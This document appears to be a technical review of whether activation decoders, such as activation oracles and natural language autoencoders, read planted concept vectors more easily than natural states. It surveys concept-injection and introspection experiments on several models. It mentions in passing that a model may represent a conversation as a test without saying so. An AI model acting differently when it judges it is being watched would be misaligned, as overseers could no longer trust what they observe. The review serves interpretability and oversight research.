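# Whether distributed, superposed and nonlinear states are harder for activation decoders to read

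## Activation decoders and the two kinds of state they are tested on

An activation decoder is a language model that takes in the internal numbers of another language model, the target model, and describes in words what they contain. Researchers build decoders because a model's written output can leave out much of what the model represents. For example, a model may represent its user as a native Russian speaker, or a conversation as a test, without saying so in its reply. A decoder might reveal this because it works from the model's internals.

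A decoder might also make up what it reports. To find out how often it is right, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. One common way to create such a case is to add a vector that stands for a concept, such as bread, to the target model's internal state. They then check whether the decoder reports bread. A state altered this way is a planted state, while a natural state is one that the target model forms by itself as it processes text. Natural states may have a messier structure than a single added vector, and researchers disagree about whether this makes them harder to decode.

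### Activations, the residual stream and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Between layers, it keeps one vector per token, usually a few thousand numbers long. This vector is called the residual stream, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as encoding everything the model has computed about the token so far. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back. Part of this computation is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

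People can't interpret the raw numbers directly, so most attempts to make sense of them start from features. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as positive sentiment or being about dogs. In the simplest account, the linear representation hypothesis, every feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and its strength is how far the activation extends along that direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Known counterexamples count against the strong form, while the weak form is nearly impossible to refute because a single linear feature makes it true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

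Whether a feature looks linear also depends on how researchers define it. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look along one direction, could tell black stones from white ones in the model's activations with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers trained the probes to tell "my" stones from "your" stones instead, accuracy rose to 99%, because the model encoded the board linearly in those terms.

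### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a decoder that answers questions. To make one, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the target model and fine-tune it with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. A researcher who wants to use the oracle first runs the target model on some text and saves the activations at one or more token positions. The researcher then writes a prompt for the oracle. It gives the layer that the activations came from, then a row of placeholder tokens (plain question marks, in practice), one per saved activation, and then an ordinary question, for instance whether the sentiment is positive. While the oracle processes the prompt, the saved activations enter at the placeholders, just after its second layer:

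h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder i, vᵢ is the saved activation, and the double bars stand for length. The oracle then writes its answer one token at a time.

The formula divides the saved activation by its own length and rescales it to the length of the activation already at the placeholder. Karvonen and colleagues do this so that vectors from different sources arrive at a consistent size. Rescaling also means the oracle receives only the activation's direction, so it cannot detect a state that lengthens the target's activation without changing its direction.

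The training set has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle has to predict the words that came before or after the point where the activation was taken. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, covering topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. The last 64,000 are questions about a hidden instruction to the target model, and they come from an earlier project, *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first circulated in 2024). Pan, Chen and Steinhardt gave a target model an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, followed by an ordinary request, and trained a decoder to answer questions such as how the assistant would speak. In some examples they withheld the instruction's activations so that the decoder couldn't learn to copy the instruction from them. The decoder then had to use the information that attention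 had carried to later tokens.

All three kinds of training example use natural activations. The labels come from knowing the text or the instruction, and the activations come from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model as it was before any special fine-tuning. The version for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reads only one middle layer, and it replaces the placeholder's activation, whereas the others add to it. An activation oracle's training therefore did not directly cover naming planted concepts, which complicates any simple account in which decoders are best suited to reading planted states.

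Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong instead of expressing uncertainty, which they were not trained to do. Anthropic, where several of the method's developers work, also warns that an oracle might draw a conclusion that the target model has not. For example, the target model may have registered various facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. If the oracle combines those facts itself and answers "Irish", it correctly describes the user but misreports what the activation represents. This is hard to rule out with natural states. A planted state avoids much of the problem because the concept is unrelated to the surrounding text, so the oracle cannot infer it from there.

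### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, explains an activation without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models as a pair. The first, the activation verbalizer, has the same architecture as the target model. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation, scaled to unit length and then multiplied by a fixed constant, replaces the embedding of one special token. It then writes a few short paragraphs. The second model, the activation reconstructor, consists of the target model's layers up to the one under study, followed by a learned linear map with an offset. It has to reconstruct the activation from the verbalizer's paragraphs alone, so anything it recovers about this particular activation must have come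 through the text.

Training minimises the squared error of the round trip. If h is the activation, z the text that the verbalizer writes and AR(z) the reconstruction, the loss is

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

over activations from a large body of text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several candidate descriptions of an activation and gets more reward for the ones that lead to a smaller error. Nothing in this loss asks for readable text, or even for true text. In early runs that started from an untrained pair, the error sometimes went down while the text degenerated into garble.

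To address this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a warm start. They cut text snippets off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one, asking it to imagine a language model reading the snippet and to list the four or five features most useful for predicting what comes next. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce the summary from the final token's activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. So before reinforcement learning begins, the verbalizer has already been trained to describe an activation as a short list of themes, weighted towards the next few words. The developers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

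The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A pair that always guessed the mean would score 0 and a perfect pair 1. The warm start typically gets to 0.3–0.4, and further training takes the published NLAs to 0.6–0.8.

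A decoder can have a high FVE and still miss a state, because directions with more variance count more toward the score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations, but nearly all of that variance lay along one dominant direction, and they missed 33% of the variance outside it. NLAs scale every activation to unit length, which removes the effect of unusually long vectors, but their FVE still weights each direction by its variance. A state that accounts for 1% of the variance could therefore be missing from every explanation at an FVE of 0.7, or even 0.98.

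### How an experimenter plants a state

The standard recipe for a planted state comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, who wanted to know whether Claude models could report on their own internals. Take the prompt "Tell me about bread." and record the activation on the last token before the model's reply. Do the same for many other words, average those activations, and subtract the average:

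v = h("Tell me about bread.") − average of h("Tell me about …") over other words

Whatever the prompts have in common, such as being polite English requests for information, cancels out and leaves a vector for bread. Lindsey also made vectors from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, for example a text in capital letters and a control prompt without them.

Planting the state means adding this vector to the model's activations while it works on something unrelated:

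h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Lindsey injected the vector at the layer it came from, which worked best about two thirds of the way through the model. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. To test a decoder, researchers give it h′ instead of questioning the model. The injection method is now widespread. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies it to 500 concepts in the open model Gemma3-27B, at layer 37 of 62 with α = 4.

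Values of α can't be compared directly across experiments, because v is not always scaled the same way. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves the vectors at whatever length the subtraction gives them. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) first rescales them to length 1. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) rescales them to length 1 and then multiplies them by the typical length of an activation at that layer. Suppose the raw vector for bread has length 50 and activations at this layer typically have length 100. With α = 2, the added vector has length 100 under the first convention, the same as a typical activation, but length 2 under the second and 200 under the third.

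Experiments also differ in which tokens they add the vector to. *Steering Awareness* adds it at the final token of the prompt, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* adds it at every token of a chosen sentence, and Lindsey's main experiment adds it from just before the question through the end of the model's answer. Even a planted state can therefore cover many tokens, though each token receives a copy of the same vector.

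### What a natural activation is made of

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write an activation under the linear hypothesis as a weighted sum of feature vectors. With one more term for whatever the sum leaves out, a simple model of a natural activation is

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ + r

Each a is the vector of one feature, each z measures how active that feature is, and r is the remainder. There are far more features than dimensions, but most of the z's are zero in any given text.

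The size and content of r depend on the method used to find the features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, sums of 64 dictionary entries leave unexplained 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, depending on the model. Some of that is surely due to features the dictionary has not learned. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate that share from the rest in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted a linear map from the activations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to the errors that sparse autoencoders made on them. The map predicted about half of the error. The other half, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, with the number of active entries held fixed. A new sparse autoencoder trained only on the nonlinear error also did worse than one trained on the predictable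 half. They conclude that the nonlinear error probably does not consist of ordinary features that a bigger dictionary would learn.

This evidence is only suggestive. Some of the nonlinear error may be a product of the method, since the autoencoder's own output predicts half of the error's variance. But putting either kind of error back into a reconstructed activation improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the error's size, so what the autoencoder misses is not just noise.

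Planting a state in such an activation gives

h′ = αv + z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ + r

and the contrast between the two kinds of state is visible in the formula. The experimenter knows v, chose α, and has a one-word label for the pair. For the natural terms nobody has a full list of the a's, the z's are whatever the text made them, and many of the features may have no good name.

The planted vector, however, is a single direction that combines several features. It is a difference between natural activations, so by the same model it is a sum over every feature that is more or less active for bread than for the average word, such as food, baking, household things, and perhaps the word "bread" itself and its spelling. It is still a clean target because its parts come in fixed proportions, all point to the same short answer, and grow together when the experimenter raises α.

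### Distributed, superposed and nonlinear states

Three kinds of structure could set natural states apart from planted ones, and writers on the subject often run them together.

A state is distributed when many features, token positions or layers carry it jointly. For example, a model might have separate directions for green, red, square and circle, all at right angles. It would represent a green square as (1, 0, 1, 0), and none of these directions alone would stand for "green square". A decoder that outputs only "green" is correct about one part but misses the full state. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this composition and distinguishes it from superposition, which people also call "distributed". In Pan and colleagues' pirate example, the state is spread over tokens, so a decoder that receives only one token gets only part of the state.

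Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so features that are active together interfere. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If the features are numbered in order around the pentagon, and features 1 and 3 both fire at strength 1, their sum points exactly along feature 2 and has length 0.62. A probe along feature 2 therefore reads 0.62, while probes along features 1 and 3 read 0.19 each. No decoder could distinguish this activation from one in which feature 2 alone fired at strength 0.62, because the two are the same vector.

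Real models have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension, so collisions this bad should be rare as long as few features fire at once. Overlap alone doesn't necessarily lose information, either. Garg and colleagues give the example of a "cat" vector and a "happy" vector that are not perpendicular, where a probe for cat that is perpendicular to the happy vector still reads the cat feature perfectly. Their main theorem shows that if k features are active at once, reading them linearly requires a number of dimensions that grows roughly with k squared, while a nonlinear method can work with a number that grows roughly with k. When many features are active, a nonlinear decoder may therefore recover some that a linear probe cannot, a case that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls nonlinear superposition.

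An encoding is nonlinear when the value can't be read from the strength of a single direction. For example, a model might place the seven days of the week at equal steps around a circle. No direction then measures "how much Tuesday" there is, and adding the vectors for Monday and Wednesday gives one that points at Tuesday. Lee and colleagues list weekdays and months among the features that researchers have found encoded as circles in real models. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that "linear" can mean either that a feature occupies a single direction or that it adds and scales as vectors do. A direction that carries the cosine of an angle is linear only in the first sense, because scaling it up gives a different cosine, possibly one outside the range of −1 to 1, rather than a stronger instance of the same one.

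A state can have any one of these properties without the other two. The green square is distributed, but its parts are neither superposed nor nonlinear. A pentagon feature that fires alone is in superposition with four others, but it is still one feature with one direction and an ordinary strength. A weekday on a circle, in a plane that no other feature uses, is only nonlinear (the plane has two dimensions, but they belong to one feature). Although the properties are defined independently, they may not occur independently in trained networks. Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same capacity: m on-off neurons can hold about m features that combine freely, exponentially many that never occur together, or a mixture in between when combinations are rare. Evidence that a decoder can read one kind of structure is therefore not evidence that it can read the others.

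### The question and three answers to it

Decoders have had success reading both planted vectors and states that models acquired in training. It remains unclear whether success with planted vectors predicts success with acquired states. Lindsey says that concept injection puts a model in an unnatural setting, and that it is uncertain how the results translate to more natural conditions.

One view is that planted vectors are easier to read because they are strong, lie along one known direction and have a one-word answer. Scores on them would then overstate how well a decoder can read distributed, superposed or nonlinear states. A second view is that a language-model decoder can read any of these forms, because it is a large nonlinear network, usually a copy of the target model, and can learn whatever code the target uses. A third view is that verbal format and reporting habits matter more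 than geometry. On this view, what a decoder leaves out depends mainly on the question it was given, the kind of description it learned to write and whether the state can be put into words.

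## The view that planted vectors are easier targets

Experimenters make planted vectors in a way that guarantees a short description. Lindsey's bread vector comes from the moment when the model is about to talk about bread, so it represents something the model can say in one word. A natural state, such as a model registering that a user's story is slightly inconsistent, may have no one-word description, and a researcher would have to decide which descriptions to accept.

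In the main experiment, Lindsey also told the model what form the answer would take. Lindsey explained in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, and would inject one about a specific word on half of the trials. The model was then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies, counting a reply as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. With vectors for 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production Claude models reported one.

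When he left out the explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies contained a hint of the concept. One, after an injection of a vector for amphitheaters, mentioned grand concert halls. This question didn't ask for a concept, so the 2 in 50 isn't strictly comparable with the 20%. But the question is closer to the situation with a natural state, where nobody announces that there is one word to look for.

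### The choice of layer and strength

Lindsey tried injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout the model, with 50 trials per combination. At low strengths Claude usually noticed nothing. At high strengths the concept dominated its replies. With "dust" injected, for example, it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. The 20% figure comes from the best combination. Picking the best of many inflates the score somewhat, since a true rate of 20% can easily show up as 12% or 28% in 50 trials. But a reworded prompt gave 18% in another 50 trials, so luck probably doesn't explain much of the result.

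*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses layer 37 and strength 4 for Gemma3-27B, similarly because that combination gave the highest rate of correct reports. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies when the vector was injected at layer 30, but in 3.6% at layer 80. Correct naming of the concept peaked at only 13.9%, at layer 70. A researcher reading a natural state can also choose the layer but, not knowing the correct answer, has no direct way to tell which choice worked.

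Experimenters choose the strength of a planted vector, unlike that of a natural state. With a scaling factor of α = 1, they add exactly the difference that the word "bread" made to the activations in a prompt about bread. With α = 4, they add four times that difference. The concept vectors for Gemma3-27B have an average length of 4,664, so the added vector's length averages about 18,700 at α = 4.

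An ordinary activation may be about as long as that. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports an average length of 19,400 at layer 31 of a 46-layer Gemma model, which the accompanying data release, *Gemma Emotion Vectors*, gives as Gemma 2 27B. This is an older model, and its layer 31 is a little deeper in relative terms than layer 37 of 62, so the figure is only a rough guide. If the planted vector is perpendicular to the activation h, its share of the squared length of the sum is

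share = ‖αv‖² / (‖αv‖² + ‖h‖²)

With these numbers, the planted concept makes up about 48% of the activation at α = 4 and about 5% at α = 1. Since both kinds of decoder use only an activation's direction, this share is roughly the signal available to them. The concept should therefore be much easier to detect at α = 4.

The comparison depends heavily on the layer. In the same Gemma 2 model, the average activation length grows from about 940 at the first layer to 42,900 at the last. A vector of length 4,664 would be about five times as long as the average activation at the first layer and a ninth as long at the last. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by expressing strength as a fraction of the activation's own length, and tries fractions from 0 to 1. If the Gemma 2 figure is about right for Gemma3-27B, α = 4 corresponds to 0.96, near the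 top of that range.

Lindsey also studied a state closer to a natural one. He told Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations aligned with the vector for that word. The activations aligned with it more closely than with the vectors for other words, but often in spikes on particular tokens, with no obvious pattern. An injected vector is equally strong on every token it covers, so a decoder that reads a single token is more likely to find an injected concept than one the model represents without injection.

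However, length alone isn't enough for a model to detect a vector. Lindsey's random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that matching two vectors by length equalizes the size of the disturbance but not the damage it does, so concept vectors might be easier to detect partly because they disrupt more of the model's processing. In Gemma3-27B, longer concept vectors had no clear advantage over shorter ones at the same α.

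### Clean vectors that models still miss

A single known direction is not enough to make a state readable. The 500 concept vectors injected into Gemma3-27B share a recipe, layer and multiplier, but the share of trials in which the model reported an injected thought ranged from 0% for silk and mirrors to 100% for garlic. This detection rate averaged 38.2%, with 63 concepts at 0% and 55 at 90% or more.

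Much of this variation depends on the vector's direction. A linear model given only the concept vector predicted 44.4% of the variance in detection rates on held-out concepts. Predictions from features active in later layers reached 62.4%, which suggests that nonlinear processing after the injection also matters. The easy concepts also differ between models. Gemma never detected irony, karma or skepticism, among others, while Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as justice and betrayal.

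The vectors also overlap more than their average similarity suggests. The mean cosine similarity between two of them is 0.032, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. But subtracting a common average from every vector pushes this mean towards zero almost regardless of the concepts, so the standard deviation is more informative. It is 0.281, whereas random directions in 5,376 dimensions would give about 0.014. Many pairs must therefore overlap considerably, and to name one of these concepts, a decoder still has to distinguish it from others with similar vectors.

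Lindsey also injected reversed concept vectors, which help separate the effect of having a clean direction from the effect of having a matching word. The reverse of the bread vector lies along the same line as the original, but no obvious word matches it. At strength 4, Opus 4.1 detected reversed vectors about as well as ordinary ones, but the words it gave for them, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. This suggests that a planted vector is easy to name mainly because a word matches it, although nobody knows what a correct answer for a reversed vector would have been.

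### Noticing a disturbance without naming it

A model that answers "yes" when asked about an injected thought may not have read anything, because injecting a vector could make it more inclined to say yes. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of yes answers didn't go up.

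The same check gave a very different result in a small model. *Detecting the Disturbance* tests Llama-3.1-8B, which appeared to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. But the injections shifted its answers just as far towards yes on factual control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the detection and control questions had a correlation of 0.999, with no difference between them on average. Yes-or-no scores from small models are therefore weak evidence of detection without this control.

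Lederman and Mahowald found that plain factual questions can be too easy a control. Under injection, Qwen3-235B rarely said yes to them, but it said yes more often to control questions that copied the framing of the experiment. At layer 30 and strength 6, it agreed 29% of the time when asked whether it detected that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes still more often to the real question at this layer, so some detection remained. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

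*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* argues that detection in Gemma3-27B is more than a bias towards answering yes. The paper tests this by injecting the difference between two concept vectors, A and B, in both directions. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, A − B and B − A both triggered detection, which could not happen if detection depended only on how far a vector points along one "yes" direction.

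A bias towards yes also can't explain how a model identifies which of ten sentences contains the injection. Llama-3.1-8B located the right sentence with up to 88% accuracy, against 10% by chance, but only when the vector was injected at early layers. The researchers attribute this to how attention routes the signal and how later layers weaken it. Relative strength may also be part of the reason, since they used vectors of fixed length and activations tend to be shorter in early layers. The answer is only a sentence number, so the model can get it right without knowing what the injected concept was.

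Models' wrong answers also suggest that they often fail to identify the injected concept. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen3-235B named in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partly identified the injected concept, its errors should have been related to it, but they tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. Stopping the injection before the model began its reply made correct answers much less frequent. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and that the correct names come from the vector pushing the reply towards the concept's name. If they are right, successful naming in these experiments is partly a side effect of steering.

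Internal evidence from Gemma also separates detecting an injection from naming its content. Fewer than 200 features in the model's later layers promote the default answer "no", and an injection has to suppress them before the model will report anything. Resetting these features to their uninjected values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The researchers tested naming separately by starting the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and letting the model finish. With the same reset, correct naming fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%.

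All this supports the view that planted vectors are easier to detect, at least when the test is whether a model notices something. An injected concept such as bread is out of place in an unrelated conversation, whereas a natural state usually fits its context. A planted concept may go unnoticed when it fits too. When irony was injected, Gemma denied detecting it, but its reply joked about being asked to understand whether something was happening to its understanding. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that the model took the irony for its own train of thought.

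Researchers disagree about whether this kind of detection counts as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether it is more than sensitivity to irregularity. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) responds that detecting a change in one's own processing is introspection, provided the report depends on the change internally and isn't a direct translation of it into an answer. Whatever it is called, an ability to detect anomalies won't help a decoder read a state that isn't anomalous.

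### Evidence that some content gets through

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that a model can recover the content of an injection. In *Latent Introspection*, they injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then turned the injection off and asked about it in the second turn. Any information about the concept had to come through what the model had stored for the earlier tokens.

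By default, the model's probability of saying yes when asked about an injection was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier internal states, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. However, injections also raised the probability of yes by up to 25.8 percentage points on control questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so uncertainty may account for part of the result.

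The researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They scored the answers in bits of mutual information, which measures how much an answer narrows down the possibilities. Perfect answers would score log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The model scored 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. The higher score is about what one would get by narrowing nine options to four or five. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits.

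Results for individual concepts varied widely around the average. Under the best prompt, the model identified programming 99.9% of the time, death 89% and truth 86%, but it never identified cats or bread. The researchers obtained these scores by converting the activation at layer 62 of 64 directly into word probabilities. The signal weakened between that layer and the output, so the model's ordinary answers would have shown less of it.

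Lederman and Mahowald object that this setup doesn't clearly distinguish recognising a concept from merely finding its word more probable after the injection. This is a serious objection to treating the results as evidence of introspection, but it matters less for decoding, because either way a language model has extracted information about a specific concept from stored activations. The results also conflict less than they might seem to with the many "apple" answers, because picking a concept from a list of nine is easier than naming one out of thousands and may require only a weak trace of the right one.

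### Self-report and trained decoders

In almost all of these experiments, a model without special training reports on itself, which is a different task from decoding. The model can't name anything if it fails to detect the injection or declines to report it, and the injection disturbs the same network that has to answer. A decoder is already trained to describe the activations it receives. Low self-report scores therefore don't show that a decoder would fail on the same vector.

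Fairly small interventions show that untrained reports leave a lot out. Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections at strength 2. After researchers removed the direction that drives its refusals, it detected 63.8%, but false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, they trained a single constant vector to improve its reports. This raised the rate of correctly named detections on new concepts by 55 percentage points, with no false alarms. After the fine-tuning in *Steering Awareness*, another model detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts.

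In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a planted pain state changed the model's behaviour and remained decodable at the point where the model formed its answer. But the model's rate of reporting the state exceeded that of matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. After training, it could name the state without error.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* objects that fine-tuning may install a new mechanism for the task rather than reveal one the model already had. This objection doesn't apply to a decoder, because the point of training it is to install such a mechanism. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) raises a more relevant worry, that trained reports may rely on signals that only correlate with the injected content.

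Some evidence suggests that skill with one kind of planted vector carries over poorly to another. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, started at 9.6% accuracy, about chance. Training with concept vectors raised this to 60.6%, but training with random vectors raised it only to 14.9%. Training with concept vectors at a single fixed layer reached 28.2%, so the model also needed practice at many layers. The models had to locate injections, not describe them, but the results give some reason to doubt that a decoder trained on clean directions would automatically be able to read natural states.

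Models never encounter injections in training, so the unnatural setting that Lindsey warns about might instead lead researchers to underestimate what models can do. In another of his experiments, he forced Claude to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as intended if he had injected the vector for "bread" into its activations before that word. This suggests that Claude normally checks such words against its earlier state, which is natural when nothing has been injected. However, checking whether a word fits that state doesn't require Claude to describe it.

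None of these experiments tests whether a model can name a natural state that matches a planted one in content and strength, so they can't show how much easier the planted one is to name. The best reasons to think planted vectors are easier are that they have one-word answers, are very strong and clash with the context. Their geometry is the weakest reason, because models miss many clean directions too. Lindsey suggests testing injected representations of whole propositions, behavioural tendencies and preferences, which would at least remove the one-word answer.

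How much easier planted vectors are for a decoder to read probably depends on its training data. Activation oracles learn from natural activations. THU-KEG's *SAEVerbalizer 27B*, a decoder built from Gemma3-27B, instead learned from 48,000 training pairs to describe single sparse autoencoder directions, injected at a fifth of the normal activation length. It could learn to do this very well without ever having to describe a complete activation produced by a text.

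## The view that a language-model decoder can read any of these forms

If a target model represents a weekday as a point on a circle, or a person as a combination of many features, its later layers must be able to extract that information from the activation for it to affect what the model writes. A decoder that starts as a copy of the target has the same layers, so it should already be able to use the target's distributed, superposed and nonlinear codes. Training only has to teach it to put their content into words. If this inherited-machinery argument is right, these structures do not make activations especially hard for the decoder to read.

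There are reasons besides inheritance to expect a decoder to read any of these forms. A decoder is a deep nonlinear network, unlike a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder. Most decoders also learn from natural activations, so an isolated planted vector may resemble their training data less than a natural activation does.

Even if the argument is accepted, it applies only to information that the target later uses. An activation may also contain information that no later layer reads, and a copy of the target would not inherit any ability to read it. A layer can also use a state without describing it. For example, it can use the day of the week to predict the next word without producing anything like the statement "this is about Tuesday".

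### Getting an activation to the layers that can read it

Suppose the target has 36 layers and the activation comes from layer 24. In the target, layers 25 to 36 read it. But an activation oracle receives the activation just after layer 2, and an NLA's verbalizer receives it in place of a word embedding, before layer 1. The vector then has to pass through more than twenty layers that never handle such vectors in the target. (The NLA's reconstructor avoids this problem, because it works from ordinary text and produces its activation at the usual depth.)

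A plain copy of the target model can't interpret a later-layer activation supplied as a word embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizer wrote nonsense without a warm start, and they attribute this to its never having been given such an input before.

They also suggest how the inherited layers might still matter after training. In their open models, they stretch the activation to about the 75th percentile of activation lengths at its original layer before inserting it, which makes it much longer than a typical word embedding. The longer the vector, the less each layer's update changes its direction. If the early layers together add a perpendicular vector of length 10, an activation of length 10 turns by 45 degrees, but one of length 100 turns by only about 6. A long vector might therefore reach the later layers almost unchanged. This is a hypothesis, and they say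 they haven't studied the mechanism carefully.

Other results show that the method of insertion matters, but not why. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raised their oracle's score on a test for invented details from 79% to 85% (higher is better) by doubling the injection strength. They offer a different explanation, that language models rarely let one token determine a whole answer, so the activation must be injected more strongly. In their runs on Qwen3-8B, replacing the embedding, as NLAs do, worked considerably worse than adding the activation after the second layer, though they didn't test this formally. Karvonen and colleagues found that inserting after the first layer instead of the second lowered scores by 1–11% on Llama-3.3-70B, while two smaller models showed no difference in training loss. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers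 could compare what the decoder's later layers compute from the inserted vector with what the target's later layers compute from the original.

A decoder may not need to be a copy of the target model to read its activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) has one model read another's activations through an adapter, a trained network that converts each activation into a row of input vectors for the decoder. On questions about the facts, topic and gist of short texts, a Qwen3-4B decoder reading Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.274 on a measure of overlap with the reference answers. A copy of Llama, which has twice as many parameters as the Qwen decoder, scored 0.286. These results show that an unrelated model can learn to extract much the same content, but they don't measure how well it reads unusual encodings in particular.

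The result was very different without an adapter. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained a Ministral decoder directly on Llama's activations. It answered 0–20% of questions correctly in categories where a Llama decoder answered 41–84%. A decoder copied from the target model therefore seems to start with an advantage, perhaps just that it uses the same coordinates, but a learned adapter can make up for not having it. This suggests that training matters more than starting from a copy. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so training can also do harm.

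### Nonlinear capacity and natural training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs may in principle access information stored nonlinearly, which linear probes and sparse autoencoders may miss. The training loss is compatible with this, since it penalises whatever the reconstruction leaves out, however the target model encoded it. But training may not find a nonlinear readout even if the NLA can represent one.

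There is only weak practical evidence that nonlinear decoders outperform linear ones. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks about a model's written reasoning, the oracles consistently failed to beat linear probes. The tasks may not have required any nonlinear information, or the oracles may have had too little training data to learn it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA explanations generally agree with the features that sparse autoencoders find, but that agreement is hard to measure because the explanations are often more specific. This agreement is some evidence that the explanations reflect the activation, but it can't show that NLAs read nonlinear codes, because sparse autoencoders represent features only as directions.

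The claim that planted vectors are unfamiliar to decoders also needs qualifying, because training on natural activations can improve the reading of planted ones. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B's activations from ordinary web text. They planted 58 concepts at layer 12 of the target and checked how often explanations of the resulting layer-24 activations mentioned them. This rate kept rising for most of training. The twelve layers in between may have helped by making the added vector more like a natural state.

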